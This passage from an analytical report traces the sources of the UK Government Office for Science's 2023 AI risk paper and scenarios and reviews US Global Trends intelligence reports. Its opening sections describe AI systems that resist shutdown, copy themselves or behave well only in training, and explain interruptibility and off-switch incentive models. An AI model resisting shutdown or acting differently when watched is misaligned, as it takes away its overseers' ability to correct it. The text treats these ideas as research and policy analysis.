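The worrying capabilities on the list are autonomy, the ability to evade shutdown or supervision, cooperation with other capable AI systems, situational awareness and self-improvement. GO-Science used "situational awareness" to mean, roughly, that a model can detect whether it is in training or in use, and might behave well only in training.

Evading shutdown is on the list because a system can have a reason to do it without any wish to survive. An AI whose goal is to win chess games, for example, will win fewer if somebody switches it off. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that a chess robot would, unless carefully designed, resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources regardless of other people's safety. GO-Science's entry on shutdown, which includes self-replication and moving code between digital locations,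 adds little to what Omohundro wrote 15 years earlier.

For possible solutions, GO-Science cited two papers from 2016. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied systems that learn from rewards. For example, a robot can sort boxes indoors or earn a larger reward by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, its owner switches it off and carries it in, so the robot misses the larger reward. It may learn to stay indoors even on dry days, which the owner never intended. It might also learn to prevent the interruptions.

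Orseau and Armstrong showed that some learning methods avoid the problem. One of them, Q-learning, rates an action by its immediate reward plus the value of the best action available next, whether or not the robot gets to take that next action, so interruptions don't distort its ratings once it has enough experience. A related method, Sarsa, uses the value of the action that actually came next, even if a human forced it on the robot, so it needs a small change to be safe to interrupt.

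Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked at the robot's incentives. Suppose a robot is considering an action whose value to its owner, U, is uncertain. It can go ahead, switch itself off for a value of zero, or let the owner decide. An owner who knows what she wants will allow the action only if U is positive, so asking her is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. This can never be worse than the robot's other two options:

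E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

If an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10, going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Asking first is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because the owner stops the robot whenever the action would be harmful. The robot's uncertainty therefore gives it a reason to leave the off switch alone. If it were sure that the action was good, it would gain nothing by asking.

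The result also depends on the owner's judgement. If she makes the wrong choice a fraction p of the time, asking is worth 6 − 10p, and the robot does better by ignoring her when p is above 0.4.

These results concern simplified learners, and as of 2023 nobody had shown that they applied to large language models, GO-Science's main subject. The office used the papers sensibly, listing shutdown systems among several possible safety measures and noting that their feasibility was uncertain.

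*Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which Toby Shevlane and colleagues published in May 2023, matches the capability list as a whole more closely. Their list of dangerous capabilities included situational awareness, which they also explained as a model's ability to tell training, evaluation and deployment apart, and "self-proliferation", which covers escape from the developer's systems. GO-Science did not cite the paper, but two of its authors, Avin and Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind, were among the experts who helped the office. They may well have pointed out some of these capabilities, though other contributors knew the same literature.

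### How old were the ideas?

The table gives the earliest clear statement by a safety researcher for each of GO-Science's items. Older statements may exist, so the true dates could be earlier.

| GO-Science's item | Earliest clear match | How close |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities for malicious people | Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | Close |
| Misapplication without malice | Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019 | Partial, as a kind of accident |
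| Poor performance, including bias | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Close on malfunctions, but bias comes from other fields |
| Interactions between AI systems | Drexler, 2019 | Close |
| Effects on society, politics and the economy | Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019 | Close |
| Loss of control | Omohundro, 2008 | Close |
| Overreliance (a category and a route) | Christiano, 2019 | Close |
| Public worry that holds back benefits | No clear match | |
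| Misalignment (route) | Omohundro, 2008 | Close, after Wiener in 1960 |
| Single point of failure (route) | Bostrom, 2014 | Partial, without the breakdown |
| Autonomy | Omohundro, 2008 | Close |
| Evading shutdown | Omohundro, 2008 | Close |
| Cooperation between AI systems | Drexler, 2019 | He thought developers could prevent it |
| Situational awareness | Bostrom, 2014 | Same behaviour, without the term |
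| Self-improvement | Omohundro, 2008 | Close, after the statistician I. J. Good in 1965 |

The risks that come closest to human extinction tend to have the oldest sources in the AI safety community. Ideas about everyday harms are older than the table shows, because economists, security scholars and ethicists often studied them before safety researchers did.

Safety researchers have since started to cite the British paper. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites it along with the Hendrycks overview and Critch and Russell's taxonomy. The British paper is now part of the literature it drew on, but a citation doesn't show that it added a risk.

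### Fifty names

GO-Science thanked 50 people by name at the end of its paper. Only five are listed under organisations in the safety community, narrowly defined: Avin and Belfield from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Anton Korinek from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Connor Leahy from the safety company Conjecture, and Charlotte Stix from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. A generous count would reach ten by adding five people who had worked on safety or warned publicly about extinction: Ho, Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Samuel Bowman of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

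Fifteen of the 50 people on the list worked for an AI or technology company, if Conjecture counts as one. Seven of those were at Google DeepMind, more than at all the safety organisations combined.

Most of the others were academics and public officials. They included the ethicist Shannon Vallor, the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, the law professor Marion Oswald, who has written about algorithms in public decisions, and Jack Stilgoe, who studies how societies govern new technology. Three medical researchers from Birmingham were also on the list. So were Hamish Hobbs and Dexter Docherty of the OECD's foresight unit, who later wrote the OECD scenarios of 2026, so any agreement between the British and OECD work is not fully independent. The list contains no trade union, consumer group or digital rights organisation.

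Counting the people GO-Science thanked is a poor way to measure influence, because it thanked people for anything from advice to comments on a draft and did not record who said what. The report's text is better evidence, and safety researchers' influence on it was uneven. They supplied all the sources for the routes to catastrophe and probably most of the capabilities. In the sections on bias, public attitudes and access to AI, GO-Science relied mainly on other people.

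### The dispute over influence

In September 2023 Laurie Clarke reported in Politico that people with ties to effective altruism were shaping Rishi Sunak's AI policy. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, and its donors paid for much of the research on existential risk. Critics thought these donors and the large AI companies had pulled the government towards remote dangers. They also suspected the companies of a commercial motive, because talk of extinction makes a product sound powerful and can justify licences that small competitors can't afford.

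Civil society groups made a second complaint. On 30 October, two days before the summit at Bletchley Park, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, wrote to Sunak calling the event a missed opportunity. They objected that the government had shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI. They saw the risks as already present, for example in the use of algorithms to sack people or refuse them loans.

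The civil society groups had the better evidence. GO-Science's acknowledgements include no unions or rights groups, which supports their complaint about who took part. The summit's agenda partly supports the complaint, because elections, bias and crime were on it but came behind misuse and loss of control. The first roundtable in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) was on misuse, including risks to biosecurity and cybersecurity.

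The charge of undue influence is harder to prove. If officials ask how AI might cause human extinction, they will consult people who study that, most of whom belong to the safety community. The influence would be undue if officials had ignored good objections or hidden the disagreement, and GO-Science did neither. It reported that many experts saw very few plausible ways for AI to cause an existential catastrophe. It cited Bender and Hanna, and a sceptical article by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell about a survey of AI researchers. It said that focusing on unpredictable future risks "at the expense of clear near-term risks" was inefficient. It also warned that the makers of a few closed models might gain disproportionate influence over their own regulation.

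The companies didn't all want the same thing either. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British public body, collected objections from inside the industry. It quoted François Chollet, then at Google, who held that no existing AI model or technique could pose a risk of extinction, even if developers scaled it up far into the future. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was also sceptical. However, the risk lists omit wilful indifference and poor safety culture, as a critic of company influence would expect. Haste could equally explain this, since GO-Science based the categories on types of failure rather than on who was to blame.

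The chapter's emphasis also supports the critics slightly. Eleven of its 20 numbered paragraphs are under the existential risk heading, although many of the experts thought such a risk very unlikely. GO-Science had a fair reason for this, since it left current harms to other reports. But someone who read only this paper would find much more detail about this remote danger than about more common harms.

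GO-Science wrote that many experts considered the existential threat "highly unlikely", probably using the words in their everyday sense. On the scale that British intelligence analysts use for such words, which the office printed at the back of the paper, "highly unlikely" means a probability of 10 to 20 per cent. But the chapter also uses "very low likelihood", which isn't a term on the scale. If the office was using the scale, the experts it called sceptical were at least as worried as Ord, one of the best-known writers on existential risk, who put the chance of such a catastrophe from misaligned AI at one in ten over the next century.

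City AM's *No10* had a headline about a threat to humanity that the government could not rule out, and reported the judgement that this threat was "highly unlikely" a few paragraphs later. The newspaper attributed that judgement to the government's own experts, but GO-Science had reported it as the view of many of the people it consulted.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, answered the distraction argument in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He was replying to a *Nature* editorial that called for less talk of AI doomsday. Price saw no reason not to care about both kinds of risk, since good regulation has to deal with both. He accepted that money and staff are limited, but thought this was a reason for the two groups of researchers to work together.

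Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the question in 2025. In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed participants headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe, but not less worried about immediate harms. All the groups were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

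This is good evidence against the idea that people who worry more about one risk worry less about others. It is much weaker evidence about governments, because the critics of 2023 mostly complained about ministers' time, research money and seats at the summit, which are limited even if ministers worry about both risks. To test whether one risk took resources from the other, a researcher would need to compare budgets, staff and parliamentary time before and after existential risk became prominent.

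Experts who rate both kinds of risk together seem to take both seriously. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey covering 24 risks, experts put the chance of catastrophic harm above 10 per cent for dangerous AI capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks, but also for inequality and unemployment, environmental damage and the concentration of power. These estimates are for a scenario in which governments and companies take cost-effective precautions.

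## Did the 2023 scenarios contain risks that safety researchers had neglected?

The 2023 scenarios contained several risks that safety researchers had spent little time on, but people in other fields had already written about almost all of them, and none looks wholly new. The best candidates for neglected risks are in the stories and the "key policy issues" attached to them, rather than in the chapter on risks. To write the stories, GO-Science's staff had to imagine how companies, voters and ministers would react to AI, and some of those reactions create new problems.

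Researchers can neglect a risk they know about because they spend their time on something else, and some safety researchers had noticed this in their own field. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone warned in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) that people who divide AI problems into near-term and long-term ones may overlook the long-term effects of current systems. Clarke and Whittlestone reviewed research in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) on how AI might change science, cooperation, power, values and the way people come to know things. Whittlestone was then a Cambridge colleague of GO-Science's advisers Avin and Belfield.

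### Safe systems and lost jobs

In the scenario "AI Disrupts the Workforce", AI causes a jobs crisis even though it works as its operators expect. The Government Office for Science concluded that policymakers would need to "look beyond control of AI systems and their misuse" and manage the wider effects.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe had made nearly the same point more than four years earlier with their idea of structural risk, in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). GovAI's summary of the article gives nuclear deterrence and cyber conflict as examples. Whittlestone and a colleague later drew on the idea in a forum post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*.

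The distinction affects what a government can do. If a model malfunctions, its developer can repair it, and if a fraudster misuses it, the police can arrest him. But if a thousand firms each replace a tenth of their staff with reliable AI, no single firm has caused a crisis, and an inspector who tested every system would find nothing wrong. A firm that holds back may also lose customers to cheaper rivals.

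GovAI's examples come from international security, but economists had long written about the risk to jobs. John Maynard Keynes wrote about "technological unemployment" in 1930. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. In 2018 Frey and two other colleagues reported that support for Donald Trump in 2016 was higher in places more exposed to industrial robots. Safety researchers had taken some interest too. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extreme profits.

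This was an old risk, and GO-Science only gave it more weight. It did this quite effectively, because an official who reads about a jobs crisis in the scenario with the highest possible safety score can't easily conclude that testing the models is enough.

### More fraud than the police can handle

In the AI "Wild West" scenario, the harm comes from more fraud, impersonation and theft than the authorities can deal with, not from a single disaster. Suppose a fraud team can close 1,000 cases a month and receives 900. If cases rise by 20 per cent, it receives 1,080, and the backlog grows by 80 a month until the team hires more staff or drops cases. British police were short of capacity before AI made much difference. In October 2022 the House of Commons Justice Committee reported that fraud made up about 40 per cent of crime and received about 2 per cent of police funding.

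Brundage and colleagues had explained in 2018 how AI could increase the number of scams by doing much of the time-consuming research and writing that a convincing message to a particular victim requires. In 2020, after a workshop that included police and government staff, Matthew Caldwell and colleagues at University College London ranked 20 crimes that AI could assist and put faked audio and video at the top.

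In 2019, Max Weiss, a Harvard student, had already shown that a language model could flood a public consultation. He used one to write 1,001 comments for a US government consultation on health insurance in Idaho. They made up more than half of the responses, and the people he tested could not tell them from comments by humans. He then told the officials what he had done.

The risk was therefore well known, though safety researchers tended to give it less weight than GO-Science did. Someone who ranks misuse by the worst possible attack will put bioweapons first and phishing far lower. A home secretary also has to consider how many cases the police can investigate. GO-Science asked whether the authorities would need AI of their own to keep up, but it didn't consider that if the police kept up, the backlog would move to the courts.

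### Agents made from modest parts

In the Unpredictable Advanced AI scenario, open-source developers overtake the large companies by linking narrow systems into autonomous agents. GO-Science knew of safety work on part of this idea. In its October paper, the UK Government cited Lukas Finnveden's 2023 post, *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, when it noted that forecasts may miss what people could achieve by combining AI systems.

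Finnveden argues that large numbers of mediocre systems could do important work before any single system matches a person. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that has just finished training one can use the same chips to run an enormous number of copies. Drexler had argued in 2019 that very broad abilities could come from many specialised services working together, without a single general agent. Neither argument implies that open-source developers would have an advantage, and under Finnveden's the advantage would go to whoever owns the most chips.

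*Frontier AI Regulation*, published by Markus Anderljung and colleagues in July 2023, came closer. It pointed out that users can give a released model new abilities by connecting it to other tools, and that it is hard to stop a dangerous model from spreading once it has been openly released or stolen. Three of its co-authors, Avin, Korinek and Ho, also advised GO-Science. There were also working examples, such as Auto-GPT, an open-source program that appeared in spring 2023. It made a language model break a goal into steps and attempt them one by one, though it often got stuck in a loop.

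The remaining claim is that the breakthrough would happen outside the big companies. The leaked Google memo had suggested something similar about models, but most of the experts GO-Science consulted thought open-source models would not catch up. The scenario is useful mainly because it exposes a gap in one of GO-Science's own suggestions. Its October paper listed compulsory reports on the training of large models as a possible safeguard, but if the danger comes from several small systems that somebody has joined together, there may be no large training run to report. GO-Science partly recognised this problem and wrote that laws might have to cover anyone who develops or uses such systems. The scenario combined known ideas, and the risk of powerful AI in the wrong hands was already familiar.

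### The historical record

In the October version of the "Wild West" scenario, people see the internet as "increasingly polluted, with concern about the historical record". GO-Science wrote nothing more about the record and dropped the clause from the longer version, which describes schools struggling to teach young people who are confused by AI content about what is true.

The clause might refer to forgeries that make it hard to establish what happened, or to AI text that fills the web and spoils later models' training data. Elsewhere in the paper, GO-Science described the second problem as "model collapse", in which new models pick up the mistakes of old ones, and cited a 2023 paper on it by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues.

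GO-Science's clause adds nothing to earlier work. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, gave a much fuller account of the forgeries in September 2022. He warned of "synthetic histories", in which a propagandist releases a series of fakes over time and ties them to real events, so that each fake seems to confirm the others. In 2020 Elizabeth Seger, Avin and colleagues had written about "epistemic security", roughly a society's ability to keep its information reliable enough to make decisions. Clarke and Whittlestone also included epistemics among their five areas.

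### Public backlash

Public worry that holds back AI's benefits was the only item on the Government Office for Science's list of future risks without a clear match in safety research. In its longer report, the office compared this worry to the reaction to genetically modified crops, which many British people disliked in the 1990s and which Britain still uses less than other parts of the world do.

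AI ethicists had used the same comparison. In 2018 Luciano Floridi and colleagues warned that fear, ignorance or overreaction could lead a society to use too little AI. They thought this might happen through clumsy regulation, low investment, or a backlash like those against genetically modified crops and nuclear power. They had therefore described the cause, the pathway and the harm five years before the scenarios.

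Safety researchers knew about the mechanism too, but at least one saw it as a reason for hope. In December 2022 Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, published the essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She listed genetically modified food and nuclear power among the technologies that societies had held back, as evidence that they might also hold back dangerous AI.

The disagreement is partly about how much harm delay does. In 2003 Bostrom estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay in technological progress of more than ten million years. He assumed that there might be a vast number of future people and that they count as much as people alive today. Someone who accepts this will hardly object if a backlash delays a medical tool by a decade, but a health minister probably will, because patients may die waiting for it.

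Bostrom's argument helps only if the backlash makes AI safer. People might refuse to let AI read their breast scans while companies carry on training their most dangerous models, in which case the public would lose a medical benefit without being any safer. Safety researchers who welcome public opposition need a reason to expect it to affect the dangerous projects.

None of the five scenarios properly tests the risk of a public backlash, because in none of them does most of the public reject AI that works well. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, GO-Science called the backlash "rampant" but still rated British adoption as medium to high. In AI Disappoints, people use little AI mainly because it doesn't work very well. One of the wildcards comes closer, with a movement of people who give up AI services even though these save them time and money. GO-Science gave official standing to an idea from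 AI ethics but did little to develop it.

### When nobody is interested any more

The AI Disappoints scenario looks good for safety because slow progress gives researchers more time. In March 2023, many experts signed a letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In this scenario, progress slows for much longer than that without anyone planning it.

The danger that a loss of interest in AI could set back safety work appears only in the policy notes. In October GO-Science asked whether this loss of interest would mean "losing momentum on existing AI safety issues". In the longer report it added that a slowdown could make it easier for countries to agree on rules, but could also lead policymakers to give the subject lower priority.

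Countries may find it easiest to agree on rules for AI when it offers little money or military advantage, but few ministers will want to spend time negotiating about it then. GO-Science thought AI might improve much more after 2030. If it does, governments could face powerful systems without the rules they could have agreed on earlier.

Political scientists call the general pattern an "issue-attention cycle", which the economist Anthony Downs described in 1972. The public becomes alarmed about a problem, realises how much a solution would cost, and moves on to something else while most of the problem remains. AI research had also been through slumps. After the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report for Britain's Science Research Council in 1973, public funding for AI research in Britain fell sharply.

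Safety researchers had noticed a different problem with slow periods. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote about a "computing overhang". If chips keep improving while software stalls, a later software breakthrough can immediately use a large stock of cheap hardware, and AI may improve very abruptly. GO-Science didn't mention this possibility in AI Disappoints, although such an abrupt improvement would make the loss of momentum more serious by leaving governments less time to catch up.

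Long-term dangers lose attention in two other scenarios. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", people talk less about existential risk than they did in the early 2020s, because the leading systems are fairly narrow and the public is worried about jobs. In the "Wild West", governments are too busy with crime to settle long-term rules. Unfortunately, GO-Science did not comment on this pattern, which a government could address quite cheaply, for example by giving an AI safety body several years of guaranteed funding and a duty to report whether or not AI is in the news.

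The individual ideas were all old, but GO-Science applied them to a kind of future that safety researchers seldom studied. This combination was new, though GO-Science did not develop it.

### The missing label

In the AI Disappoints scenario, companies hide the AI in their products and regulators struggle to oversee it. By 2030, better AI is again spreading through ordinary software, with little publicity. The Government Office for Science expected AI in online services to receive less scrutiny, which could worsen addiction and polarisation.

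Something like this had already happened. In 2005 John Markoff reported in the *New York Times* that, at the field's low point, some computer scientists had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" because they feared being seen as dreamers. A year later Bostrom told CNN that much advanced AI was already in everyday products, and that people stop calling something AI once it becomes useful and common.

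Lawyers had worked on the regulatory side of the problem by trying to define AI. The law that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 listed the techniques, such as machine learning, that would bring a product within its scope, so a company could not have escaped it by changing its advertising. This partly answers GO-Science's worry about regulators, but a definition doesn't tell an inspector which of several thousand products to examine. An inspector who relies on marketing and complaints to find AI products will miss some when the word "AI" disappears from the marketing. Customers may not help much either, since only 17 per cent of adults in a British survey cited by GO-Science said they could often or always recognise when they were using AI.

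At the time, people worried more about the opposite practice, companies claiming to use AI when they didn't. In 2019 the investment firm MMC Ventures looked at 2,830 European start-ups that others had classified as AI companies and found no evidence of significant AI in about 40 per cent of them.

Unlabelled AI is the scenarios' best candidate for a new risk mechanism. A legal scholar may well have connected disappointing products, missing labels and weaker regulation before 2023, because law journals often discussed how to define AI. The idea is still useful because an official who took it seriously would ask companies to register systems by what they do, and set up the register while companies were keen to advertise their AI.

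### Chips and volunteers

A smaller candidate for a neglected risk appears in the scenario AI Disrupts the Workforce, in which Western countries begin to make more advanced chips at home. That should protect them from interruptions in supply, but GO-Science thought it would also make the world's blocs less dependent on one another and conflict more likely. Specialists in international relations have argued for generations about whether trade prevents war. The argument has been applied to chips since at least 2001, when the journalist Craig Addison claimed in *Silicon Shield* that the world's need for Taiwan's electronics industry helped protect the island from a Chinese attack.

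The other candidate is GO-Science's suggestion, in Unpredictable Advanced AI, that the misuse of open-source agents could permanently damage the reputation of open-source developers, who also build critical parts of widely used software and security systems. GO-Science did not say what would happen next. Perhaps companies would stop using the developers' code, or new liability rules would drive volunteers away. Open-source groups had already raised the second concern in April 2023, about a proposed European law on the security of digital products. GO-Science's suggestion therefore gives a different cause for a harm that people in software were already worried about.

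### Is any of it new?

The best argument for GO-Science's originality is that it considered what happens if AI disappoints. Safety researchers study advanced AI, so they have little reason to ask what happens if it doesn't arrive, but officials would still have to deal with fraud, biased decisions and nervous investors. The less familiar risks also support the argument because they come from how people respond to AI. Companies conceal it, voters reject it or ministers forget about it, and none of this requires the technology to do anything unusual. Clarke and Whittlestone organised their survey around what AI might change, and a reader could go through all five of their areas without being prompted to ask about these responses.

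However, GO-Science wrote very little about the risks that seem least familiar. It gave unlabelled AI and lost momentum a few sentences each, partly as questions rather than analysis. The risks it described at length, such as mass unemployment and AI-assisted fraud, have the clearest earlier sources. Anything its many specialists mentioned in a workshop had probably already appeared in an article or talk.

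The second argument is stronger on new risks, because none of the candidates is new. The first is stronger on mechanisms. Unlabelled AI, fading attention and agents that fall outside rules about large training runs would each give an official a reason to change a plan. A safety researcher who already knew Finnveden's and Drexler's work would probably learn little from the scenario about agents, but might learn more from AI Disappoints.

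## What did national intelligence reports say about advanced AI?

Intelligence analysts wrote about AI mainly as a tool for rival states, criminals and employers, and said very little about AI that people might fail to control. The longest public record of their views is *Global Trends*, a series that the National Intelligence Council began in 1997. The council, which writes long-range analysis for the US intelligence agencies as a group, published a new edition roughly every four years to help each administration plan its security strategy. The editions of 2012, 2017 and 2021 show how its view of AI changed.

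### From factory robots to "runaway AI"

The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2030* (2012) did not treat AI separately. Its technology chapter covered information, automation and manufacturing, resources, and health. The council thought robots might replace all human labour in some factories, which could make automation cheaper than moving the work to a poor country. It also thought that citizens who feared an Orwellian state might press governments to restrict large data systems, and that terrorists might use cheap drones to deliver explosives. Its list of eight "black swans", unlikely events with large effects, included a severe pandemic and a solar storm but not AI.

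Safety researchers had already published their central argument. Omohundro's paper on why a machine might resist shutdown was four years old, and Huw Price and two colleagues had announced the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk a few weeks earlier. But the omission is easy to understand, because few people worked on the subject, and the neural network that convinced many computer scientists of the value of deep learning had won an image-recognition contest only that autumn.

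In January 2017 the National Intelligence Council warned that automation and AI would change industries faster than economies could adjust. Workers might lose their jobs, and poor countries might lose the usual route to growth through cheap factory labour. In a scenario called Islands, AI disrupts more industries than economists expected, and the displaced workers turn against international trade.

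The most striking passage on AI is in another scenario, Orbits. India and Pakistan are in a crisis in 2028, and commanders on both sides rely on AI systems for advice. The systems misread signals meant to deter as signs of an attack, the crisis gets worse, and one side uses a nuclear weapon. This happens without anyone misusing the AI or losing control of it, which is very close to the structural risk that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described two years later, using nuclear deterrence as one example. Military analysts had raised this kind of risk earlier, however. In 2016 Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, compared autonomous weapons to the trading programs behind the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, which reacted to one another faster than people could step in.

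By then Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had been in print for more than two years, and Amodei and colleagues had published their paper on accidents. The council still worried about jobs and military judgement, not about the goals an AI might pursue. This was in line with an October 2016 White House report, which had concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy.

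The 2021 edition, *Global Trends 2040*, finally gave AI a section of its own. In ODNI's *Structural Forces*, from the site of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies, the council covered much more ground:

- Jobs: AI will transform almost all industries, creating some kinds of work and eliminating others, so countries will need to retrain people.
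- Surveillance: privacy may "effectively disappear", and authoritarian governments especially will use the data to monitor and control their people.
- Weapons: AI will give strong advantages to armed forces that adopt it, but will also raise the risk of unintended fighting or escalation.
- Competition: the race for technology is bound up with the rivalry between the United States and China, and new technological "hegemonies" may emerge in the 2030s.
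- General intelligence: a future system may match or exceed a person's capacity to understand and learn.
- Loss of control: "runaway AI" is one of several existential risks.

The last two entries cover nearly everything in the chapter on those subjects. The council defined artificial general intelligence but did not discuss what would happen if someone built it. It listed runaway AI with engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war as "anthropomorphic" risks, presumably meaning anthropogenic, or caused by people. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks included all four.

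The council described such events as low-probability. A year earlier, Ord had published an estimate of one in ten for misaligned AI. Neither judgement rests on much data, but Ord gave a number and explained his reasons, so readers can challenge them.

### What AI does in the worlds of 2040

AI plays an even smaller part in the five scenarios in the same edition. According to ODNI's *Scenarios for 2040*, the council built them from three questions, none of them about technology: how severe the coming global challenges are, how states and others engage with the world, and what states prioritize.

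AI's role is clearest in the Renaissance of Democracies scenario, in which the United States and its allies lead a democratic revival. In ODNI's account, research institutes, companies and governments in rich democracies share their work on AI and biotechnology after the pandemic, and the resulting boom pays for better public services. By the mid-2030s these countries lead in AI and robotics and agree on standards to limit the harm from technology. China and Russia fall behind because repression drives their scientists abroad.

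In A World Adrift, the West stagnates and China gains influence without taking on world leadership. ODNI mentions Chinese help with surveillance systems and Chinese technology standards, but not AI by name. It doesn't name AI in Competitive Coexistence either, where the United States and China trade heavily while competing for influence. In that scenario, the Chinese camp relies on public surveillance, and rich countries track guest workers by their biometric data.

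In ODNI's Separate Silos scenario, globalisation breaks down, trade shrinks, blocs try to become self-sufficient, and information stays within separate national or regional networks. In Tragedy and Mobilization, a food crisis caused by environmental damage sets off a worldwide reform movement led by the European Union and China.

In these stories, progress in technology mostly depends on politics, with open societies inventing more than divided ones. In 2023, GO-Science also considered how AI might affect politics, making AI's capability one of its five critical uncertainties and working out possible political reactions. An official who used only the American set could plan for a strong or a weak China, but would have no scenario for a sudden advance in AI that surprised both governments.

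### A complaint about conventional wisdom

The political scientists Michael Horowitz and Philip Tetlock of the University of Pennsylvania had already identified a habit that might explain this when they reviewed the series in *Foreign Policy* in September 2012. Their main complaint, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The World of 2030*, was that the reports kept "treating the conventional wisdom of the present as the blueprint for the future".

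They accepted that the job was extremely hard. They noted, in the opening reprinted in The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (2012), that most experts do only slightly better than chance when they predict events five years ahead, and *Global Trends* looks 15 to 20 years ahead. Some forecasts were right, such as one in 1997 that Saddam Hussein would no longer rule Iraq by 2010. But the edition published nine months before the 11 September 2001 attacks did not mention al-Qaeda or the possibility of an attack on American soil. Horowitz told The Washington Times (2012) that analysts had noticed the growing threat from non-state groups but lacked the imagination to see where it might lead.

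Gregory Treverton, who chaired the council from 2014 to 2017, made a milder version of the same complaint. He wrote in an article for SMA, a consultancy, that the edition about 2015 had done "pretty well" but relied too much on straight-line projection.

Duck of Minerva's *Can't stop thinking about tomorrow…* (2012) reported that Horowitz and Tetlock wanted the council to attach explicit, testable probabilities to possible futures. One common way to score such forecasts, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 90 per cent to an event that happens scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Over many questions, the scores show which analysts and methods deserve more trust.

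The National Intelligence Council left the year out of the 2017 edition's title because, as Treverton explained in the introductory letter, a date conveyed "a false precision". The year came back in 2021, but the scenarios still had no probabilities, so nobody can score most of what the council wrote about AI. One of the few testable numbers in the technology chapter was an estimate that 64 billion objects would be online by 2025. The research firm IoT Analytics later counted about 21 billion connected devices, though definitions of a connected device vary a lot.

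In a passage quoted in Giddy Minds' *analyzing the future* (2012), Horowitz and Tetlock still argued that the exercise was worthwhile even if the reports hardly improved anyone's knowledge of the future, partly because it put intelligence analysts in touch with other people. Their remedy works better for some questions than others, since a 20-year forecast can't be scored for 20 years, and the analyst may have retired by then.

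### The edition that never came out

On 20 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced that she was closing the Strategic Futures Group, the team that wrote *Global Trends*. In ODNI's *Fact Sheet*, her office accused the team of pursuing a partisan agenda. It also rejected a draft of the 2025 edition, which it said violated professional standards and "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities". The closure was part of a larger reorganisation. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reported that the office would shrink from nearly 2,000 people that February to about 1,300.

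Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, denied that the series had ever had a political agenda. According to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, former officials thought the draft's warnings about climate change had interfered with the administration's support for fossil fuels. Paul Pillar, a former CIA analyst, objected in QOSHE's *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future* that Gabbard had canceled an already written report.

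ODNI published its accusation but not the draft, so outsiders could not judge the analysis. But its second charge, that the draft contradicted the president's priorities, is a poor reason to reject it. US intelligence standards require analysis to be independent of politics, and a long-range report that never contradicted those priorities would be of little use to the president.

The series ended with the 2021 edition, published 20 months before ChatGPT. Gabbard also told the agencies' research arm, IARPA, to concentrate on near-term problems. IARPA had funded the forecasting tournaments of the 2010s in which Tetlock tested the kind of scoring he and Horowitz had recommended. The 2017 edition's announcement is now on an ODNI website marked as archived.

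### How well did the British forecasts do?

The UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* came much closer to what Horowitz and Tetlock wanted. Officials wrote it for the Bletchley summit of November 2023, drawing on intelligence assessments, research and expert advice. It covers generative AI, meaning systems that create text, images or other content. Many of its judgements use words that stand for a range of probabilities, so a reader can check them.

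The forecast horizon is slightly unclear because some judgements cover "the next 18 months", which ended in April 2025, and others run "to 2025". The grades in the table reflect what had happened by the end of 2025, which favours forecasts that something would happen over forecasts that it wouldn't.

| Judgement | Likelihood | Result by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The pace of development slows | Unlikely (25–35%) | It did not slow |
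| Larger and better language models come out | Almost certain (95–100%) | Happened |
| Open-source models overtake the leading commercial ones | Highly unlikely (10–20%) | Did not happen, but the gap narrowed |
| AI fully automates hacking | Unlikely (25–35%) | Did not happen, but came close |
| AI lets less skilled attackers do what they couldn't before | Almost certain | Happened |
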